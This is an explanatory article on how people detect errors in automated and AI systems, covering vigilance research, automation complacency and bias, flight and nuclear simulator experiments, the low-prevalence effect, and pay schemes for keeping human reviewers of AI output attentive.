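# How people notice faults in robots and automated systems, and why it gets harder as the systems improve

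## What it takes to notice that an automated system is wrong

Automated systems fly aircraft, run chemical plants, read medical images and write software. In most of these settings, a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it when it goes wrong. This is called human oversight, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems. Most research on how well people do this job comes from human factors, the field of psychology and engineering that studies how people work with machines.

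People can miss errors even in a device as simple as a calculator. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, gave students an on-screen calculator that added 15% to certain answers. One question asked how old a grandmother born in 1942 was in 1994, though some students saw it as a bare subtraction. The answer is 52, but the calculator showed 60. Of the 94 students who used it for this question, 20 retyped the calculation or entered the right answer themselves. Among students with a normal calculator, 97.5% got the answer right, so the question itself was not the obstacle. On a harder calculation, a tuition bill of $6,766 divided by 12 credit hours, 8 of 109 students retyped it or corrected the answer.

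A fault is a defect or wrong input that causes, or could cause, a system to behave incorrectly. An error is a single wrong output or action, whatever its cause. In this experiment, the altered program was the fault and the 60 was an error. People can notice an error without ever finding the fault behind it, and a fault can exist for a long time before it produces any error.

### Five steps, each of which can fail alone

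The watcher has to look at the right moment, know what correct behaviour would be, see that the actual behaviour differs, blame the machine rather than themselves, and act in time. Separating these five steps makes it easier to say where a particular watcher went wrong. *Understanding human management of automation errors* (McBride, Rogers and Fisk, 2013) instead divides the job into detecting, understanding and correcting errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into having the right information, detecting it, interpreting it correctly, being able to act, and having a workable action to take.

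In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments from around 1950 to support the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a nearly eventless display effectively for more than about half an hour. Plant managers had tried to keep their operators attentive by making them log the readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

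An attentive person may still not know enough to recognize a wrong output. In a later experiment by LaCour and colleagues, the calculator gave 0.5 × 0.9 as 3.45. The product of two positive numbers below one is always below one, but only 26 of 99 users reacted. In all three experiments, students who scored higher on numeracy tests were more likely to react. The chance of a $5 gift card made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious of the calculator. Because the reward was so small, this is weak evidence about people with more at stake, but it suggests that effort cannot fully replace knowledge.

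The difference also has to be visible. Automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, in Bainbridge's word, by compensating for it. If a tank leaks and the controller pumps harder to hold the level, an operator who watches the level sees a normal reading until the pump reaches its limit. Large errors are easier to see only for someone who has a sense of the right answer. When the researchers made the calculator add 120%, so that the grandmother's age came out at about 114, 53 of 87 users reacted, and the improvement came mainly from students who saw the question in words. The same number is unremarkable as the answer to a bare subtraction. In another experiment, reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, people monitored an algorithm's estimates of performance and adjusted 64% of those with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest, which were at least 26 percentiles off. The adjustment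 rates alone don't show whether people overlooked the large errors or had no better idea of the true value.

Someone who gets an odd result may not know whether the system or their own action caused it. A student who retypes a sum may suspect the calculator or their own typing. Only 4 of the 120 students with the faulty calculator in the first experiment reported any suspicion at the end, though the comment box asked for general feedback and did not ask about the calculator. Bainbridge described the same uncertainty in an operator who takes over a process after a long period of watching. When the process responds oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control action was clumsy.

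Even a correct diagnosis can come too late. Some failures in a pressurised water reactor develop within seconds, and Bainbridge thought a human response to these was useless and the protection had to be automatic. In slower cases, the watcher needs permission to intervene, the skill to do so and a willingness to accept the consequences of being wrong. A night-shift worker who spots a fault but has no authority to stop the line can't complete the last of the five steps.

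### Counting what the watcher catches

Reliability is the share of cases in which the system is right. Suppose that a system with a reliability of 90% produces 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong, and that a person marks each output as right or wrong. The detection rate is the share of the system's errors that the person notices. A false alarm is a correct output that the person takes for an error. Here are four imaginary watchers:

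| Watcher | Errors caught (of 10) | Detection rate | False alarms (of 90) | Correct verdicts (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0% | 0 | 90 |
| Flags only what looks badly wrong | 5 | 50% | 2 | 93 |
| Flags at the first doubt | 8 | 80% | 12 | 86 |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 100% | 90 | 10 |

A person who accepts everything judges 90 of 100 outputs correctly but catches none of the ten errors. This person still scores higher on overall accuracy than someone who flags outputs at the first doubt and catches eight errors. Detection rate alone is also misleading, because a person who rejects everything scores 100%. Measuring a watcher's performance therefore requires both overall accuracy and detection rate.

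Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory, a standard tool of perception research, for this purpose. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

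d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the person flags, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. Both watchers in the middle rows have a d′ of about 2. They see equally well, and one of them simply speaks up sooner. An employer who tells staff to "be more critical" may only be moving them down the table.

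As errors become rarer, a smaller share of a person's flags will be right, even if the person's ability to spot errors stays the same. In the table, the person who flags at the first doubt makes 20 flags, and 8 of them (40%) point to real errors. If the system improves until only one output in 100 is wrong, and the person keeps the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 6% of the flags will be right, while the person who accepts everything will score 99%. The person who flags may well conclude that flagging is a waste of time.

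False alarms matter because people add errors when they "correct" outputs that were already right. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard of oversight is therefore synergy, where the person and the system together do better than either alone.

### Complacency, bias and the other terms

Automation complacency means checking a system less often than its actual error rate warrants. A pilot who stops checking the fuel gauges because the computer has always managed the fuel is complacent if the computer fails often enough to justify checking them. A missed error does not prove complacency, because someone who checks at a sensible rate will still miss some. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention.

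Automation bias means following a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence oneself, even when the advice is wrong. For example, a driver might follow a satnav's directions into a closed road despite passing a sign that marks the closure. This differs from complacency, in which a person checks the machine too rarely, because the driver may be watching the screen the whole time and still give its directions too much weight.

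Researchers also sort the resulting mistakes by what the person did. In an error of omission, the machine gives no warning and the person fails to act, as when a spell-checker misses a wrong word and the writer leaves it in. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice, as when the writer accepts a bad correction. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link missing advice with complacency and incorrect advice with automation bias. This pairing is useful but loose, since a person can also take the lack of a warning as advice that all is well. Parasuraman and Riley call both monitoring failures and biased decisions misuse, meaning too much reliance on automation.

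Several other terms recur in this research:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of automation | How much of a task the machine does, from gathering information to deciding and acting | One satnav shows a map; another also chooses the route |
| Situation awareness | Knowing what is happening in a system, what it means and what will happen next | A driver sees the fuel light, knows that 50 km remain and realises that the next station is further off |
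| Out-of-the-loop problem | Poorer detection and takeover by people who have only been watching the machine do the task | A passenger who has to grab the wheel needs a moment to work out where the car is heading |
| Feedback | What a system shows about its state and actions while it works | A washing machine displays "rinse" and the minutes left |
| Transparency | How far a person can see what a system is doing, why, and how sure it is | A weather app gives a 60% chance of rain and shows the radar picture behind it |
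| Cognitive forcing | Making people form their own judgement before they see the machine's | A doctor enters a diagnosis before the screen reveals the program's |
| Deskilling | Loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over | After years of satnav, a driver gets lost in their own town without it |
| AI agent | An AI system that carries out many steps with tools, such as editing files or running programs, with little human input | A program reads a bug report, changes the code and runs the tests |

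The evidence that transparency helps with these problems is uneven. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants worked with an aid that recommended a left or right manoeuvre. The extra information from a transparent aid did not measurably help them catch more of its errors. They followed wrong recommendations 60.6% of the time when the aid was transparent and 51.3% of the time when it was not, a difference well within chance. They did catch some errors, since across both groups they followed wrong advice less often than right advice (56.6% against 75.3%).

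### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from the cockpit. In her account, the designer sees the human operator as unreliable, wants to remove them, and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine and take over or call for help when it fails.

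Taking over from an automated system requires practice, which operators no longer get when the system does the work. An experienced operator can bring a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Manual skill fades with disuse, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people retain it by using it and seeing the results. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must take over suddenly has no time for this. A takeover usually means that something unusual has happened, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

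Later researchers called these effects the out-of-the-loop problem. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* lists reduced vigilance, lost situation awareness and weaker manual ability among the consequences of moving people from operating a system to supervising it.

Bainbridge thought the problem was in some ways worse for monitoring, even though monitoring takes no manual skill. The plant owner installs the computer because it makes decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. A person who cannot match the computer's speed or handle as many variables cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds the same irony in AI, where developers build many systems, including some for medical diagnostics,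 to outperform the human experts who end up overseeing them.

Her "impossible task" argument assumes that checking a result takes the same abilities as producing it, but checking often takes less skill. A student who cannot divide 6,766 by 12 can multiply the faulty calculator's answer, 648, by 12 and see that the result, 7,776, does not match. The argument is strongest where no such shortcut exists or there is no time to use it.

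Much of the rest of Bainbridge's argument can be tested. If she is right, people who have only been watching will detect errors later and take over less well than people who have been in control. Monitoring will also get worse when a system has worked acceptably for a long time, which researchers have since tested in flight simulators. Unaided skill will decline once a machine takes over the work, and researchers have looked for this in colonoscopy. She also expected generations of operators to differ, because the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, and their successors would never have acquired those skills. It would count against her if watchers detected errors as well as controllers did, or if people who had never done the job by hand detected them as well as people who had.

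Even if these predictions are correct, a better machine can make the whole arrangement safer despite a worse watcher, provided that the remaining errors are no more harmful than the old ones. For example, two errors get through if the machine makes 10 in 100 outputs and the watcher catches eight, but only one gets through if the machine makes a single error in 100 and the watcher misses it.

### Three meanings of "more capable"

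Whether people lose the ability to monitor a machine as it improves depends on the kind of improvement. A system can improve by making fewer errors. For example, a spell-checker that used to get one word in 50 wrong might now get one in 5,000 wrong. The writer could still recognise a bad correction but has less reason to look for one, so the main risk is that they stop looking.

A system may also take over more of the task without becoming more reliable. A car that holds its speed leaves the driver to steer. If it steers too, the driver has less to do and less direct contact with the road, and is likely to lose situation awareness and take longer to act.

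The system may also do work that the watcher could not do unaided. Someone who reads a machine translation from a language they do not know can spot clumsy sentences, but not a mistranslation that reads fluently. Paying more attention would not help, because they have no standard for judging whether the translation is correct. They need a second source or a way to check the translation that is easier than translating.

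Each kind of improvement calls for a different response, such as more frequent checks, more practice at the controls or better means of verification. New products often combine all three kinds of improvement, so a simple comparison of people using an old system and a new one is hard to interpret. An experimenter can isolate one kind, for instance by varying only how often the machine makes mistakes while keeping the task and the people the same.

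## Flight-simulator experiments on monitoring reliable automation

In a flight simulator, an experimenter can change how often the automation errs while keeping everything else the same. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that did this with 40 people, who flew a simple simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

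The participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the middle of a window. They kept the two main fuel tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks, and the pumps sometimes stopped working. They also watched four gauges for temperature and pressure, a task that was mostly automated.

Every ten minutes included 16 malfunctions at unpredictable times, in each of which one of the pointers shifted away from the centre of its gauge. The automation usually detected the malfunction, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When it missed one, as it was programmed to do sometimes, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the malfunction cleared. The automation's reliability was the share of the 16 malfunctions that it detected.

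For one group, reliability was constant. The automation caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of the 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

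In the first ten minutes, the two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly. By about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was doing substantially worse. The group with varying reliability went on to catch more than 80% of the automation's errors, while the constant group caught about a third. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to detect every malfunction themselves. The constant group's detection rate rose but stayed below the other group's.

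The participants could read the gauges, since both groups had detected malfunctions at similar, high rates during practice, when they controlled all three tasks manually. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the monitoring task, those people detected the errors very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Detection was poor only when people had to monitor the automated task while doing two manual ones.

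Within the constant group, people whose automation missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes were no better at catching malfunctions than people whose automation missed two. The subgroups were small, so a modest difference could have been missed, but people did not adjust their checking to the machine's record. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this in their 1992 report with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". In this account, a person forms a view of a device when they first use it, and similar experiences later strengthen that view. Automation that is good in one ten-minute block and poor in the next keeps the view from settling.

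In a separate study in the same report, 18 people alternated between ten minutes of doing a task by hand and ten minutes of watching the automation do it. Their manual performance did not drop significantly when they took the task back. This suggests that a short spell away from the controls does little harm, but it does not contradict Bainbridge, who worried about skill fading over months and years of monitoring. The same people were poor at noticing the automation's lapses. Afterwards they reported 50% of them in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. Having to report from memory probably lowered these figures.

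### When the automation errs only once

The automation in the earlier design missed two malfunctions every ten minutes, which would be unacceptable in an airliner. To get closer to real equipment, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure*, had the automation err only once in a 30-minute session, either near the beginning or near the end. Among people who had other tasks to do at the same time, more caught the error when it came early. A single error yields only one hit or miss per person, so such experiments give coarser estimates than those with dozens of errors. However, they can show how someone reacts to a machine that they have never seen make a mistake, which the earlier design could not.

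Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They also tested whether people would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired monitoring. As reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it less well. Their monitoring also declined as they gained experience with the system, and it was worse still for displays that took more mental effort to check.

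This seems to conflict with the 1992 report, in which the level of reliability made no difference. The results probably differ because the studies covered different ranges of reliability. Automation that catches 56% or 87.5% of malfunctions fails often enough for anyone to notice, whereas a nearly perfect system can go for several sessions without giving its user any reason to doubt it. Parasuraman and colleagues had themselves suspected that complacency would matter at reliabilities between 99% and 100%. Bailey and Scerbo's finding on trust is harder to interpret because trust and monitoring both changed with reliability. Trust may have caused the poorer monitoring, or people may have learned that the displays rarely needed checking.

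### Neglect or sensible economy?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, explains these results through attention. When someone neglects a joystick task, the target drifts away at once. An automated task runs well without attention most of the time, so a busy person gradually moves attention from it to the manual work. Each uneventful minute then makes this seem like a good decision. The review found the effect in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. This explanation fits the result that detection was good when monitoring was the only task.

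Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), argued that the misses in these experiments do not prove complacency. Looking at a gauge takes time, and if the gauge almost never needs attention, the best policy is to look at it rarely. To prove complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person ought to look and show that the person looked less often.

The ten-second limit in the simulator shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a participant glances at the gauges once every 30 seconds and recognises any malfunction on sight. A ten-second malfunction then has a one-in-three chance of being visible during a glance, so this perfectly regular observer catches about a third of the automation's errors, much like the constant group. To catch them all, the observer would have to look every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes. With the more reliable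 automation, the observer would find nothing to do on 58 of those glances.

If people in the constant-reliability group had been saving their attention for more useful work, they should have done better at the joystick and fuel tasks than the varying-reliability group. In the 1992 report, the two groups performed these tasks about equally well, but the varying-reliability group caught far more errors. The constant-reliability group could presumably have looked for errors more often too, without doing worse at the other tasks. With so few participants, though, a small difference in performance would have been hard to measure.

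*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* answers the demand for a standard with a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. By this standard, people using automation with constant, high reliability did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient. The detection rates in these experiments are therefore good evidence that busy people miss many errors when automation has constant reliability, but weaker evidence that the people were at fault.

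### Rare targets in visual search

Rarity also causes misses when there is no automation to rely on. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for an object, such as a tool, among overlapping, half-transparent pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

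WBUR (2011), a Boston radio station, gave an example from one of Jeremy Wolfe's talks. When 20 bags that contain weapons are mixed into a pile of 40, a typical searcher in his experiments misses about four of them. When the same 20 bags are mixed into a pile of 1,000, the searcher misses eight or nine, even though the weapons are no harder to see.

People seem to miss rare targets more often because of two changes in their behaviour. According to Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, rarity typically lowers false alarms as well as detections, which suggests that people demand stronger evidence before they report a target, a shift in what signal detection theory calls response bias. They also stop searching sooner when a display seems empty. Both habits make sense for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, since "nothing there" is nearly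 always the correct answer, but they are dangerous where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm.

Attention also plays a part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked mind wandering in 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and attributed most misses of rare targets to it. Another possible explanation is haste. When experimenters let searchers take back their last answer, the searchers caught mistakes they had made by responding too quickly. Letting people undo answers may not fully solve the problem, though. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn and points to evidence of it in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

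The radiologists' case comes from a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe. According to *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a special session where half the cases were positive. Readers missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the special session. The session differed from a working day in other ways too, so rarity may not account for the whole gap. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* estimates that rarity could explain about half of the cancers that screening misses.

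When people search for many kinds of target, some kinds can be rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, but found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Similarly, someone reviewing an automated system that errs in many ways may see some kind of error every day and still be poor at spotting a kind that appears once a year.

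Someone who checks an automated system's output does a similar search, and the faults become rarer as the system improves. The comparison fits best when a person inspects finished outputs one at a time. It fits the simulator gauges less well, because another agent was already monitoring them and malfunctions were frequent.

### Planting errors to keep watchers alert

When errors are rare enough to go unnoticed, an employer can plant extra ones. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then tells the screener it was a test. Planted errors give people more targets to find and feedback on how they are doing. The employer also knows where the planted errors are and can calculate a detection rate from them, whereas in ordinary work nobody knows how many errors the watcher has missed.

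The laboratory evidence for this remedy is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving the detection of rare targets, including making people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. Adding some common targets to the search for rare ones did not help. The only method that helped was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people after each answer whether they were right. It also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain came from people being more willing to report a target.

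Like these bursts, the flight simulator's varying automation gave participants frequent errors with feedback. Every second block contained seven errors instead of two, and the pointer jumped back to the centre when a participant pressed the right key. This cannot fully explain the better detection, however, because people with constantly poor automation also had frequent errors and feedback, yet detected few errors. The change in error rate from one block to the next seems to have mattered too. An employer who plants errors at a steady rate may therefore get less benefit than one who varies the rate.

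*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes two other influences. The effect of motivation is encouraging because, according to the Scientific American article, people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they search, and telling themselves that the task is important isn't enough. False feedback is less attractive because it means misinforming people about their own performance, which an employer could hardly keep doing once the staff found out.

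Planted errors take up working time, and they have to look like real ones. If the weapon planted in an image of a bag always has a slightly sharper outline than the bag around it, screeners will learn to look for sharp outlines. The employer must also remove any planted error that the watcher misses, which is easy with an image on a screen but much harder with a change to a running chemical plant.

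### What it costs to pay for vigilance

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, argued that paying workers to stay attentive becomes more expensive as the AI they monitor improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. When the AI is nearly always right, a worker who approves everything does almost as well as one who checks everything, so the employer has to pay a lot more to make checking worthwhile.

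Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, put this into a simple model. The AI errs with probability p. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e), which is the detection rate. A final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the worker misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − p(1 − q(e)). If the employer pays R for each correct output, the worker's expected gain is

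R × [1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

Extra effort raises the worker's pay only in the cases where the AI has erred. The worker therefore adds effort until the expected extra pay, R × p × q′(e), equals the extra cost of effort, c′(e), where the prime marks stand for the rate of change. For illustration, suppose that the detection rate equals effort and that the cost of effort is e²/2. The condition then becomes R × p = e, or

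R = e / p

To get a detection rate of 80%, the employer must pay 8 units per correct output if the AI errs in 10% of cases, 80 units if it errs in 1% and 800 units if it errs in 0.1%. The worker's effort costs 0.32 units each time. The employer pays nearly all of the money for outputs that were correct anyway.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any pay scheme based only on the accuracy of the final outputs, including random spot checks and bonuses for high overall accuracy, the necessary pay grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero. It may grow much more slowly than the simple payment per correct output, though. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, their general lower bound rises with the logarithm of 1/p. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this bound triples, while the simple payment rises a hundredfold. Practical schemes may not come close to the bound.

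The result also assumes that pay cannot fall below zero. In the example with 1% errors, a fine of 80 units for each missed error would give the same incentive as a reward of 80 for each correct output. A worker who catches 80% of the errors would pay the fine on only one output in 500, an average of 0.16 units per output. Fines of this size would be unacceptable in most jobs, and anyone who dislikes risk would want higher wages in return. Still, professional liability works somewhat like this, since a doctor or an accountant who signs off a wrong result can lose far more than the fee.

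Yin and colleagues' own remedy is for the employer to deliberately make the AI's answer wrong in a known share of tasks, called sentinels, and pay a bonus for each one the worker corrects. If 5% of tasks are sentinels, a bonus of 16 units produces a detection rate of 80% in the same simple model, because 0.05 × 16 = 0.8. The worker earns the bonus on 4% of all tasks, so the average cost is 0.64 units per task. These figures don't depend on the AI's error rate, so the scheme keeps the worker's effort up however good the AI becomes, provided that the worker cannot tell sentinels from ordinary tasks. To make sentinels realistic, the employer can reuse the AI's real past mistakes.

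In the model, workers are rational and know the AI's true error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines workers who misjudge the AI's capability and divide their effort accordingly, so a better AI may not produce better joint results. Pay also works only if effort improves detection, so a bonus would not help someone who cannot recognise an error. In the calculator experiments by LaCour and colleagues, the chance of a reward did not make students more suspicious of wrong answers.

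Faced with these costs, an employer may sensibly stop paying for oversight. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three possible responses: delaying the adoption of better AI, accepting its occasional failures without a human check, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If a reviewer knows that a translation program handles contracts well but struggles with poetry, they can check the poetry, where errors are common enough to justify the effort, and leave most of the contracts alone.

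### How many errors get through

A lower detection rate is bad news about the watcher, but the public cares about the errors that nobody stops. Their number is

missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

The following figures are invented:

| Situation | Outputs | Error rate | Detection rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 80 | 20 |
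| Better system, less alert watcher | 1,000 | 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Better system, ten times the output | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 30 | 70 |

In the second row, the person monitoring the machine catches a smaller share of its faults, but the machine has so many fewer faults that fewer go unnoticed overall. Someone who looks only at detection rates would wrongly conclude that the improvement had made things worse.

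The better system loses its advantage if people use it about three times as much, because at seven missed errors per 1,000 outputs, about 2,860 outputs produce the original 20. It also loses its advantage if the average missed error does three times as much damage as before, since seven errors then do the damage of 21 old ones. Errors could easily become more damaging when a system learns to handle routine cases first and keeps failing in unusual ones, or when its owners give it more important work because of its good record. The simulator experiments cannot show how likely this is, since every malfunction on the gauges was equally harmless.

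An organisation might not notice such a change, because it learns mainly from the errors that someone catches. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes this point about human review of AI output. Between the first and third rows of the table, errors caught fall from 80 to 30 while errors missed rise from 20 to 70. A manager who counts only reported errors would see a clear improvement. Planting errors and counting how many are caught would reveal the true detection rate.

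The third row is also optimistic because it assumes that reviewers check ten times as many outputs with the same care. At five minutes each, 1,000 outputs take about 83 hours to review and 10,000 take about 833. Without more staff, reviewers must skip outputs or hurry, and the detection rate falls further. Naito cites a surge in Japanese patent applications, which rose in December 2025 to about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Hiring helps only for a time if the workload keeps growing at a compound rate. In Naito's model, which uses assumed rather than measured growth rates, doubling the staff delays the point at which a workload growing by 30% a year exceeds what they can review by just 2.6 years.

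## Control-room simulators and the dispute over more automation

A plant alarm that used to point out a problem may now also recommend a response or carry it out. If the system breaks down, the operator has to do by hand whatever the machine had been doing. Researchers disagree about whether people handle a breakdown worse when the machine had been doing more. Experiments done mostly with students suggest they do, but a smaller set of experiments with professional nuclear operators found no such effect on performance.

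### Stages and levels of automation

In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided the work that a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Within each stage, the machine can do a little or a lot, which is the level of automation. Suppose that a valve sticks open and water drains from a tank. An alarm system could help in any of these ways:

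| Stage | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Highlights the falling water level among the other readings | Shows only the readings that bear on the leak |
| Analysing information | Lists several possible causes | Names the stuck valve as the cause |
| Choosing an action | Lists several possible responses | Recommends closing the backup valve |
| Carrying out the action | Closes the backup valve once the operator agrees | Closes it and tells the operator afterwards |

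One system has a higher degree of automation than another if it does more within a stage or covers later stages, all else being equal. An alarm that names the stuck valve and recommends a response is therefore more automated than one that only names the valve. Other pairs are hard to rank, such as a system that makes a complete diagnosis but leaves the decision to the operator and one that makes a rough diagnosis but recommends a single response. Researchers have no common unit for comparing the extra diagnosis with the extra advice.

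### A trade-off in 18 experiments

Wickens and his colleagues expect that the more a machine does, the more it helps while it works and the more performance suffers when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the idea in a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier research) of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation.

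They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, ranked them again by how well people did, and calculated how closely the two orders agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation, −1 if it worsens with every step and 0 if there is no overall trend. Conditions that did not differ significantly shared a rank. In an experiment with three degrees of automation, for example, tau is +0.82 if people did best with the highest degree and equally well with the other two. The researchers then averaged the results across experiments:

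| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it themselves | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These averages support the trade-off but show only its direction, so a tau of −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by 34%. The results also varied, and more automation went with worse performance after a breakdown in only five of the nine experiments.

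In the breakdown experiments, the automation stopped working altogether and people had to take over, which is different from spotting a wrong output in a system that seems to be working. The meta-analysis counted missed errors and acceptance of wrong advice as signs of poor situation awareness, and also included direct tests of what people knew. The results for situation awareness were more mixed, as it fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

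The loss after a breakdown seemed to be much larger when the machine chose what to do than when it only analysed the situation. In six experiments that compared the two kinds of system, the average tau was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little evidence. A possible reason for the larger loss is that an operator who receives only a diagnosis still has to work out a response, and so keeps thinking about the state of the plant.

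Onnasch and her colleagues found that each step up in automation seemed to add some risk. They did not find the medium level that some researchers had hoped would bring the benefits without the drawbacks. A designer therefore has to weigh the routine benefit against the rare loss. Suppose a more automated alarm saves the operator two minutes on each of 500 ordinary problems but adds 20 minutes on the one occasion when it breaks down. It saves 980 minutes overall, but it's still a bad choice if the tank runs dry in those 20 minutes and the reactor overheats.

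### Licensed crews in nuclear simulators

Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology think this makes the results a poor guide for complex workplaces. *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* points out that two of the four used military personnel whose expertise did not fully match the task. Of the other two, one used air traffic controllers and the other used airline pilots. Only the experiment with controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect of more automation.

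Jamieson and Skraaning's main evidence comes from a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room of an entire nuclear plant. Eight crews of three licensed operators carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. They worked by hand in one condition, and in three others a computerised procedure system did progressively more of the work. In each scenario, a valve failed to close. The researchers measured how quickly and how well the crews responded, along with their workload and situation awareness.

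*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports that more automation had no detectable effect on workload or on how the crews dealt with the valve. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems and poorer cooperation with the automation as it did more of the work. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018), which presents the data, accepts that the out-of-the-loop ratings support the lumberjack effect.

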